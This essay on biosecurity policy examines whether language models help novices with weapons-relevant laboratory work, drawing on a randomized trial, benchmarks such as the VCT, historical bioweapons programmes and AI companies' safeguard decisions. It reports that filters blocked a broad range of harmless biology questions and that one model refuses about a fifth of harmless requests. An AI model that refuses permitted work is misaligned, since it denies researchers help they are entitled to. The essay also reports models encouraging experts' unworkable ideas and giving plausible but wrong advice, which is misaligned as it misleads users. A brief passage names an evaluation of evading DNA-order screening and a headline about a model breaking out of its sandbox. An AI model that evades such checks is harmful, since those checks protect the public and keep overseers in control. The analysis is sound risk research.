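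A standard calculation from the raw counts puts the true difference between the groups anywhere from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect". A seven-point gain would more than double the completion rate, which would matter a great deal to someone worried about weapons.

But the trial did rule out some predictions. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They clearly overestimated how many novices would finish with a model's help, since 27% would have been about 21 people and far fewer finished. The predicted gain of 15 points is also well outside the range consistent with the data. The predicted ratio of 27% to 12%, or 2.25, is harder to exclude, because with so few finishers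 the 95% range for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The power figures also show how much the result should change someone's opinion. The trial would fail to find a significant gain at least 95% of the time if the models had no effect, and 27% of the time if they tripled the odds. The null result therefore favours "no effect" over a tripling by about 3.5 to 1, but over a doubling by only about 1.5 to 1. These ratios use only whether the result was significant, and the AI group's slight deficit counts a little further against a large gain. The trial should make a large effect seem much less likely, but it is only weak evidence against a modest one.

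Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also values the trial for establishing how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. That baseline would make a gain of, say, 15 points in a later trial easier to interpret than it would have been in 2025.

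### Did the models give bad advice?

Even if the models helped novices modestly, we need to explain why they didn't help more, since they had outscored nearly all the virologists who took the VCT. The novices may not have known how to use them. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a model can often give useful information about a photograph of a failed experiment. Some people barely used the models. Yet those who used them more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. If access were all that mattered, heavy users should have done better. Hong and colleagues conclude that getting good help from a model may take more skill than people can learn in four hours of training.

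Another possibility is that the advice was wrong. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. DNA assembly required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got both wrong. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The Hindustan Times article from May 2026 quotes Joe Torres, another senior author, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

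In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much this had mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on DNA assembly. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and decide how to join them. A language model should be most useful for these choices, because they need no manual skill.

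Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. Of those 60, 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The original coding counted 56 as having requested the right materials, which made it look as though nearly all of the 60 had a good plan and most then failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks for what people used in their last attempt, and found that 27 had used a wrong combination and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

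| | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Originally counted as requesting the right ones | 56 |
| Used a workable plan, according to the notebooks | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Twelve successes out of 56 is a 21% success rate at the bench, and 12 out of 29 is 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore argue that the models' mistakes, and not only a lack of hands-on skill, may have contributed to the weak result.

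The 41% probably overestimates how well novices in general would do with good advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper figure. The 29 people who reached a workable plan despite poor advice may have been abler or more careful than the rest, and so better at the bench too. The trial's results point that way. Only people who had grown cells successfully could go on to produce the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production completed the core sequence. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. In fact, 5.2% and 6.6% did, so successes were concentrated in the same people, whether because of talent, effort or staying until the end.

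Counting only the last attempt also pushes the 41% up. Beginners who start with the right pieces but make a mistake at the bench may well blame the plan and switch to the wrong pieces if they can't tell why the experiment failed. They would then count as planning failures. Counting everyone who ever used a workable plan as a planning success would give a lower rate that is less open to this problem.

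Suppose, though, that better models had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan. If the 31 who lacked one had then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 people, or 32% of the group, would have assembled the DNA. If they had succeeded at half that rate, about 18 people, or 24%, would have. In the internet group, 18% did. So fixing the planning errors might have turned a small deficit on this task into a gain of roughly 5 to 15 percentage points.

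The effect on the main outcome would have been smaller. Only about 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, a separate task with its own supplies. Even if all of them had also assembled the DNA, the completion rate would have been 18%, well short of the 27% forecasters expected. To reach 27%, the models would also have had to help more with the virus. The recoding of the DNA task doesn't show whether bad advice held people back on the virus task.

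A wrong plan also doesn't prove that a model caused it, because the novice might have ignored good advice or described the problem too badly for any adviser to help. Transcripts are better evidence on this than counts of failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models in mid-2025 frequently gave incorrect advice and handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. Experts wrote the VCT's questions, so it doesn't test how well a model handles badly written ones.

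SecureBio has an interest in this explanation because it also makes the VCT and several similar tests. High scores on those tests would look more meaningful than the trial suggests if its result came from mistakes that newer models no longer make. The trial's funders included a body with the opposite interest, the Frontier Model Forum, which is an industry group for AI developers. The Forum also had a seat on the advisory board, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Neither interest is a reason to dismiss the work. The recount is based on what people wrote in their notebooks, and another team could check it.

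### The limits of written advice

The other view is that the trial shows written advice can do little for someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for DNA assembly, 17 still failed. At most one in five people succeeded at producing the virus or at measuring RNA, with or without a model. Both groups found videos more useful than any single model.

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says in the Hindustan Times article that producing a dangerous virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. How much the need for this know-how holds novices back is a larger question, since some of it is manual skill and some is judgement.

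The results for growing cells and assembling DNA are the opposite of what we'd expect if the problem were simply that text can't teach manual skill. People are supposed to need a mentor to learn how to keep cells alive for weeks without contaminating them. Yet more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it, and the models helped more with this than with anything else. The models did worst on DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty was in reading and comparing sequences.

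The evidence suggests that both problems were real and that their weight differed between tasks. On DNA assembly, more people failed before starting lab work than during it. 17 never requested materials and 31 had an unworkable plan, while 17 had a good plan but still failed. The same breakdown for the virus and RNA tasks would show whether this pattern holds more widely. Recoding the internet group's notebooks in the same way would also help. If that group made as many planning errors, it would seem more likely that the models failed to improve on a search engine than that their bad advice made planning worse.

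Righetti also suggests that trials like this one may understate how much models can help people outside a study. People may need longer than eight weeks to learn to use a model well, and other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Participants also couldn't study outside their sessions, as a determined person would. But the ready-made laboratory and a DNA task simpler than real work probably raised success rates in both groups. It's hard to say whether these features made the gain from AI look larger or smaller, because a supplied laboratory removes an obstacle that models can do little about, while a simplified planning task leaves them less to help with.

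### Newer models

The 2025 trial can't show what a novice could do with a 2026 model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that set participants back most, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But they tested the quality of the models' advice, not how novices perform with it. As of November 2026, there seems to be no published randomized laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models.

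Tests of the models alone give mixed results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) covers the same field as the trial's DNA task, but requires models to produce complete experimental designs and protocols. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. On the part that requires a full protocol, it passed 27% of the time and failed all ten attempts on 14 of the 50 tasks.

The failed designs are more worrying for a novice. According to *BenchBench-Cloning*, they usually look like complete, well-argued plans, with mistakes that only someone who already knows what the experiment needs would notice. Torres described the 2025 models similarly. Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one plan is right, but a beginner has no good way to find it except by trying the plans. Some designs failed because the write-up was incomplete, not because the biology was wrong, so the scores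 may understate how often the designs would work.

These results are compatible with what Rodriguez and colleagues found. Hong and colleagues had simplified their DNA task, and a model could have become reliable at the simple version while still failing at the full one. If so, repeating the trial would probably show more uplift with the same tasks, and much less with tasks closer to real projects.

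*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about real laboratory procedures, points to a similar limit. Models were better at working out what the experimental evidence supported than at judging, as an expert would, which approach was most likely to work. This may be why their scores differed between troubleshooting and adapting a procedure.

OpenAI has its own evidence on both sides of this question. Its *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a DNA-assembly procedure 79 times more efficient. But the novices in Active Site's trial had access to GPT-5 for the last two and a half weeks, and DNA assembly was the one task on which they didn't outdo the internet group. The two results measure different things, since a better procedure is useful only to someone who can already carry one out. In November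 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which tests how well models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. These tasks are closer to what a novice needs than exam questions are, but the benchmark, like the VCT, tests models without a person using them.

### Repeating the trial

Righetti argues that researchers should run a trial like Active Site's about every six months, and use the results to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each new model. Four new frontier models came out during his trial. He puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so he thinks money is less of an obstacle than people assume. Staff are harder to find, since the trial took four people's full attention for over a year. He adds that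 once the participants are in place, giving some of them another model is straightforward.

An exact repeat of Active Site's trial would again have too few participants. If about 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence again, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. A larger trial would cost more, although many of the costs are fixed. Researchers could instead allow more time or choose tasks that more people can finish, which would make a gain easier to detect. They could also register progress through the steps in advance as the main outcome, which would properly test the most encouraging result of 2025, an exploratory finding.

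Governments may be better placed than a small non-profit to do this regularly. AISI already works on the question, but its best-known recent finding is about writing protocols. The Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 the institute said major models could reliably produce protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Many of Active Site's participants lacked a reliable protocol on the DNA task, so the finding makes it more plausible that newer models would help. It doesn't show how many novices could carry out such a protocol.

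In autumn 2026 the UK also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* calls the first of its kind in the world. It is meant to use AI to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is contributing £100 million, enough in principle to pay for dozens of trials on the scale of Active Site's. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, and Google DeepMind plans to work with the lab and provide access to its models. All three companies' models would be obvious candidates for a new trial. If the lab runs one, it will need to publicly register the main outcome beforehand and use judges who don't know which samples came from people with access to a model, as Hong and colleagues did.

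## How far does hands-on know-how stand in the way?

Novices in Active Site's trial seem to have failed because of both bad plans from models and their own mistakes at the bench. A better model can fix the plans. Whether it can also make up for missing experience depends on what that experience consists of. People on both sides of the argument call this experience tacit knowledge, but they often mean different things by the term.

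### What a written test can reach

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, which is sensory and conceptual knowledge that they can't reduce to written information. Vogel (2013), in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, traces how later scholars of science extended the idea. In a SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) use a common division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal types.

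Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could put into words but usually hasn't. An experienced baker may use less water on humid days without ever adding that to the recipe. Once someone writes such knowledge down, a question-and-answer test can cover it. SecureBio's claim that the VCT quantifies tacit knowledge is fair if it means this kind, since the test's questions come from virologists' laboratory experience. Models did well on these questions even though web searches rarely answer them, so this knowledge may be less confined to experts' heads than people assumed. Either someone has written it down where a quick search doesn't find it, or a model can work it out from related material.

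Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as knowing by touch when dough has been kneaded enough. A person can describe kneading accurately and still bake a bad loaf, so a written answer can't show that they have the skill. The VCT's photographs come closest to testing it, because reading an image of cells takes a trained eye. But an expert chose each photograph knowing that it mattered, whereas a beginner has to notice that something looks wrong before thinking of taking a picture.

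Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A restaurant kitchen may serve two hundred good dinners a night even though no cook there could explain how the whole operation works. Vogel reports that some scholars treat such knowledge as the sum of what the members know, which another group could in principle reassemble. Others think long collaboration produces knowledge that can't be divided among the members. The VCT partly tests communal knowledge in the first sense, since its answer key pools several virologists' judgement and models match it better than one virologist does. It can't show whether a team could work together on a long project.

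The VCT is also limited because experts overlook some of their own skills. Vogel cites David Gooding, who studied how scientists work and found that they leave their skills out of their accounts once they have mastered them. The virologists could write questions only about problems they remembered solving, so the VCT may lack habits that would save a beginner's experiment but that no expert thought to mention. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists the VCT under "Knowledge (Formal and Tacit)" and describes tacit knowledge as important for carrying out laboratory work. A reader could easily take that to include manual skill, which the VCT doesn't test.

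### What the weapons programmes found hard

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, makes the fullest case that know-how is a strong barrier. It compares the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller secret ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Her research included two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan and interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of scholars' reviews of the book.

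One of her main examples is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which she describes again in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a production site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there couldn't make it until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the procedure to the local equipment, conditions and expertise took three more years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. If professionals with samples, full instructions and state support couldn't make the weapon without the designers' help, a novice with a chatbot seems unlikely to succeed.

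Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames the way governments and groups organised the work. According to Eden's introduction to the reviews, poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority weakened the US programme. In the Soviet Union, central planning, political interference and secrecy led staff to focus on "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results.

Secrecy hurts small groups too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her journal article of the same title as the book that hiding a programme makes it harder for its members to share what they know. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. The cult had recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism. Yet its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a nerve agent, not a biological weapon, and killed 13 people.

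Vogel found a similar gap between instructions and results in open research. In 2002, virologists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built a virus from commercially available materials, and their published account alarmed policymakers. According to Vogel, the experiment worked only after the team had learned to judge, by sight and other senses, when one preparation was ready. People without that skill later failed to repeat the experiment, although they had the written protocol and free access to the materials. The skill is a form of somatic knowledge, and users could still lack it even if their model answered every VCT question correctly.

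All this is good evidence that documents alone don't transfer a weapons programme, but weaker evidence about someone who can ask a model questions. The staff at Stepnogorsk needed people who could find out what was going wrong and suggest changes, and a model can do some of that. The history doesn't show how much of their help the visitors could have given by telephone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that much of this help passes between people who work side by side, often without either of them noticing. She adds that a model's advice is still only written information, which a user needs skill to apply and adapt to local conditions.

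Some of the programmes' difficulties also came from scaling up to military quantities, which a small group might not attempt. And the barrier did not stop the Soviet Union, which went on to produce anthrax bacteria by the hundreds of tons despite the delays and inefficiency.

The historical cases are also old, and biologists' tools have improved since. Eden asked in 2016 whether the argument would survive new gene-editing methods, and proposed finding out exactly when tacit knowledge comes into play and what determines the error rate. Vogel answered earlier claims of this kind by arguing that new tools often create new work. The small bacterial genome that the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2008 took ten researchers, three outside companies and several years to build. Vogel cites studies of commercial biotechnology which found that innovations typically took 35 years to become useful.

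Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would remove the skill barrier. That record is a good reason to distrust the prediction about AI, but it isn't decisive, because most of the earlier technologies were tools that users had to know how to operate, while a language model can explain how to operate them.

### The case for a lower barrier

Brent and McKelvey reject the idea that making a weapon requires know-how that nobody can put into words. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's post about their RAND paper, they count knowledge as tacit only until someone expresses it. They therefore break technical success into smaller capabilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and ask whether a model can give guidance on each.

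Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned from online sources, and worked through repeated problems on his own. They claim that his work was more complex than handling cells and genetic material in research on animal viruses. They then talked with three models from 2024 and concluded that all three could accurately guide a user in producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They chose the same virus that Vogel had used to show how much depends on an experimenter's senses.

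Nobody carried out the models' instructions, so the conversations can't settle the disagreement with Vogel. The researchers also asked the questions themselves, and a novice might have asked worse ones and accepted worse answers. Breivik's success shows that an untrained person can learn a difficult technical task, but it is one success among an unknown number of attempts. He worked with chemicals, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living organisms are less predictable because they change and react to how people handle them. Breivik also had no language model, so if his case carries over to biology, it shows how far a persistent person could get with the internet alone, which is the baseline in an uplift study.

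Jia and colleagues make a more limited argument. They agree that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, since it often takes years of practice and a mentor to acquire. But they think people who cite "tacit knowledge" as a reassurance confuse this judgement with basic laboratory skill, which is much quicker to learn. The first two columns below come from their ranking, and the third matches each skill with the closest evidence so far.

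| Skill | Time to learn | Closest evidence about AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Laboratory trials |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months | Laboratory trials |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | MBCT |
| Adjusting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years | *BenchBench-Protocol* |
| Diagnosing failures that the documentation doesn't cover | Years | VCT |

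Jia and colleagues argue that basic skill is widespread, pointing out that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Teenagers have also grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but not that they can learn them alone. Most degree students have teachers and a working laboratory for several years. Active Site's novices, who had a laboratory but no teacher, are a better test of that, and most of them learned to grow cells but not to assemble DNA or produce the virus.

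Jia and colleagues disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mainly about which skills a dangerous outcome requires. They say the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says people always have to adapt a protocol to a new site, because the water, equipment, supplies and staff differ. Adapting a protocol is the second-hardest skill in the ranking. If she is right, a few weeks of practice would leave a novice well short of the skill needed, even for a simple route.

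### Is the hardest skill the one to test?

A test of the hardest skill seems to deserve the most weight. People can pick up routine technique in weeks, but not an expert's ability to diagnose a strange failure. A model that supplies that ability would replace the part of the training that takes longest. On this reasoning, the VCT is better evidence of uplift than a quiz on basic methods.

But the hardest skill matters only if the task requires it. Jia and colleagues note that some expert judgement may be hard to acquire yet unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. If foundational skills are enough, a high VCT score shows that a model can provide help an attacker doesn't need. Outscoring virologists would then be weak evidence of uplift, even if the risk of an attack were high. That risk would come mostly from how easily people can already learn the basics.

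Advice on an unusual failure is useful only to someone who can run the experiment well enough to encounter one, so the MBCT is probably more informative than the VCT for a beginner. The VCT becomes more informative as a person's basic skills improve, because more of the remaining failures are the kind it covers.

By the same reasoning, AI would give little uplift if either extreme view of know-how were right. If know-how is a trivial barrier, people can get past it with videos and practice, and if it consists entirely of bodily skill and years of teamwork, a model can't get them past it. Uplift is largest where people are stuck for lack of something an adviser could tell them, which is the weak kind of tacit knowledge. The VCT is good evidence that models have a lot of this knowledge, but it can't show how often people get stuck because they lack it.

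### Equipment and materials

Even someone with all the necessary knowledge and skill needs a suitable laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Peppin and colleagues quote an American commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly raise the risk because they offered nothing beyond what was on the internet. Models have since beaten virologists at troubleshooting, but better models don't remove the need for a laboratory.

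Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to a laboratory, and Li and colleagues think that automation and outsourcing may make it easier to do without one. Jia and colleagues' evidence about amateurs also suggests that basic equipment is spreading beyond institutions. Equipment may still be an obstacle today, however. A laboratory good enough for a competition project may not be good enough for dangerous work, and someone using an employer's laboratory has colleagues who might notice what they are doing.

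Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of export controls suggests that equipment and know-how are harder to separate than either side implies. A secret programme has to buy technology from whichever suppliers it can, and the pieces may not fit together or suit its needs. Its staff then have to do extra experiments, which exposes gaps in what they know. A shortage of the right equipment therefore increases the need for the kind of judgement that models are getting better at. A model that can suggest how to adapt a procedure might recover some of the lost time, although it can't supply missing equipment.

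The objection is therefore strongest against claims about a complete beginner working alone, and much weaker against claims about someone who already works in a laboratory.

### People with some training

A person with a biology degree and a laboratory job, but no experience of virology, may gain more from a model than a beginner would, because they can already do routine lab work, ask precise questions and catch some bad advice. Their questions would also be closer to the VCT's than a novice's would be. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think-tank, says in the May 2026 Hindustan Times article that people with advanced biology degrees may have better chances of uplift. Trials of novices exclude these people by design. Brent and McKelvey criticise existing tests for overlooking gains to people who already have skills, and Meta's preparedness report treats low-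 and moderate-skill attackers separately from high-skill ones.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees a paradox for novices, because people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. She accepts that experts can interpret a model's answers better, but says they would still have to check them in the laboratory. The available evidence on trained people fits her view fairly well. The Hindustan Times article reports Anthropic's finding that experts with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster, and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments, than experts who had only the internet. But every protocol contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged it and built on it.

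Those errors matter less than they seem to if the user can learn from a failed attempt. A trained person who follows a flawed protocol may be able to work out which step went wrong, while a beginner may not know whether the protocol or their own technique was at fault. A study that ends when participants hand in a written protocol misses this difference, so it would understate what a trained person could achieve over several attempts. It would also miss any mistakes they made at the bench.

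Another objection is that trained people almost never want to do harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, and the FBI blamed a government biodefence researcher. This is reassuring about full experts, whom AI may not help much anyway. It is weaker evidence about the larger number of people with partial training, some of whom may be missing only a few skills.

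The importance of partly trained people depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that one American adult in a million wants to carry out a biological attack, and that the rate is the same among biology graduates. Ten years of degrees at the 2022 rate would be about 1.3 million graduates, against some 260 million adults. That gives about one would-be attacker with a biology degree and 260 without one. If a model raised the graduate's chance of success by two percentage points, it would have to raise everyone else's by only a hundredth of a point to add as many successful attacks. No trial could come close to detecting a gain that small, so a null result among novices can't show which group matters more. But if complete beginners have no realistic chance even with a model, nearly all the added risk comes from people with training.

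Trained people are also worth studying because their gains should appear with earlier models. They can get useful help from a model that still makes mistakes a beginner would miss. Researchers who wait for a clear result among novices could therefore detect the gains late. Joe Torres, one of the Active Site researchers, says in the Hindustan Times article that the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps laboratory-trained experts or people who are especially skilled at using AI.

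One difficulty is that trained people differ much more than novices do. The results of a technician with three years of cell work and a professor with twenty years of virology shouldn't be averaged together. Researchers could instead have each person do two matched laboratory tasks, one with a model and one with only the internet, and compare the results. Half the participants would use the model first, so that practice didn't favour either condition. The tasks would have to be safe, new to the participants, and hard enough that a competent biologist would sometimes fail, since otherwise a model couldn't raise the success rate.

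## Did AI companies treat the scores as proof?

Companies had to decide how to release their models before anyone had run a large laboratory trial with novices or trained people. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each put stricter biological safeguards on a new model while saying they had not established that it gave uplift. High test scores mattered to the companies mainly because the scores made it harder to call a model harmless.

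### Claude Opus 4

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic requires stronger protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. Until May 2025 the company released every model at AI Safety Level 2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 adds filters and security meant to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states. A model needs Level 3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a biological weapon and use it.

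The policy also requires Anthropic to apply the higher level unless it has determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at Level 3, it wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed those protections. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says Anthropic couldn't rule out the risk, but "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

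Under a rule like this, the company has to show that a model is safe enough for the lower level. A low score is an easy way to do that, but the company loses that evidence once scores are high, whether or not the model gives uplift. Anthropic later gave this as its reason, writing that improving performance on its evaluations meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds.

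Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety document it published with Opus 4, covers about ten evaluations, including the VCT. A high VCT score can't have been enough to trigger Level 3, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already beaten the virologists' average and was still at Level 2 when Opus 4 came out. In April 2025, Chow found in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that Anthropic was reporting VCT results in its system cards without proposing specific protections. The trial in which people drafted attack plans seems to have counted for more. Anthropic reported that people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, which was below its fivefold threshold but too close to rule out the risk.

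### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's equivalent rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called "High" for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were about to reach this level. In July it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High as a precaution, acknowledging in the system card that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI said much the same about GPT-5 a month later.

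In OpenAI's own troubleshooting tests that summer, its models beat the average human on one set of questions and trailed the median scientist on another. Someone who took such scores as proof could have argued for either classification.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, made the most direct link between the VCT and a safety policy. The researchers behind the test had sent their results to the major companies months before publishing them. According to Chow, xAI acknowledged the paper in its risk management framework of February 2025 and said it would "potentially utilize" safeguards on virology questions, such as training Grok to decline harmful requests and filtering what goes in and out. "Potentially" makes this a weak commitment. OpenAI told Chow that it had released o3 with new biological safeguards, and that these had flagged 98.7% of unsafe conversations in a thousand-hour test. Google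 declined to comment.

Companies differed in how much they relied on question sets. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no published information on biological testing by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A month later, the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with an uplift trial on people. It gave OpenAI no credit for its early trial of GPT-4, perhaps because that model was no longer current. A company that runs no such trials has little besides test scores to base its decision on.

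### Precaution and what it costs

The argument for acting without proof is that leaving out a filter that was needed is a much worse mistake than adding one that wasn't. An unnecessary filter takes up some researchers' time, and Anthropic can remove it later, but a missing one may let someone use the model to do irreversible harm. Waiting for a trial like Active Site's would also take too long, because the model it tested would be old by the time the company added protections.

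Anthropic says it also released Opus 4 at Level 3 to develop and test its protections before it was sure it needed them. It designed them to block extended help with a whole weapons project rather than single facts that anyone can look up.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). If that's right, at least some of the people worth worrying about have scientific training. But this is weak evidence for uplift, because the work might not have supported a weapon, and blocking it doesn't show that Claude would have told the scientists anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

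The safeguards hindered legitimate research more as they widened. Since June 2026 Anthropic has released its most capable models in two forms. Fable is for everyone and has strict filters, while Mythos is the same model with looser filters for vetted users. When Fable's filters block a question, an older or weaker model answers it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions triggered this switch.

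Anthropic seems to have agreed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic could remove that many blocks and still consider the model safe, most of the original blocks weren't protecting anyone. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 40% fewer biology blocks than the previous version. The filters still stop most biology research tasks, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

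Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which makes the limits on access less of a problem for established laboratories. The option to apply is probably less useful to a student or small group that needs an answer today.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also weaken the case for precaution. In the earlier invented example, protections cost 1 unit and prevented 10 units of harm if the model gave uplift, so they were worth having once the chance of uplift passed 10%. If half of the would-be attackers would switch to an open-weight model, the protections prevent only half the harm, and the chance has to pass 20%. Open-weight models can have safeguards too. Reflection AI says its model Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests across all subjects. But anyone with a copy can retrain it, and Beam also fails to comply with nearly one in five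 harmless requests.

Another objection is that every new model will pass the threshold. Anthropic described the Opus 4 decision as provisional and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. Yet in July 2026 Anthropic still applied Level 3 to Claude Opus 5. By then Active Site had published its null result for novices with access to models including Opus 4, but Anthropic's rule requires ruling out uplift, and the trial was too small to do that. Nobody has run one that is large enough.

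Anthropic now uses the original precaution as a premise. On known weapons, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, argues that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models, "which we have conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is Anthropic's current name for the threshold on known weapons. By this reasoning, a new model counts as having reached the threshold if it is more capable than the last one.

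This presumption doesn't apply to every model. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, which is weaker than its best models, gave only limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this. The presumption may be correct for the best models, which improved a great deal after Opus 4. But readers learn little about a 2026 model's real uplift from the CB-1 label, since Anthropic would apply it whether the uplift was large or just hard to rule out.

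### The VCT in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic still runs the VCT on new models. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it is one of three automated evaluations for known weapons. The second is a set of long-form tasks that require a model to work through the design of a complex virology project. The third tests whether a model can get past the checks that companies make on DNA orders. Anthropic got some of these scores from an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, because refusals would have lowered them.

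| Evaluation | Result Anthropic would find notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | 58% |
| Long-form virology, first task | Above 80% | 81% |
| Long-form virology, second task | Above 80% | 87% |
| DNA-order screening | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

The threshold for the VCT is the virologists' average score, and Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times that. No plausible frontier model would now score below the threshold, so the result can't change Anthropic's decision. A very low score would mainly suggest that something had gone wrong with the test.

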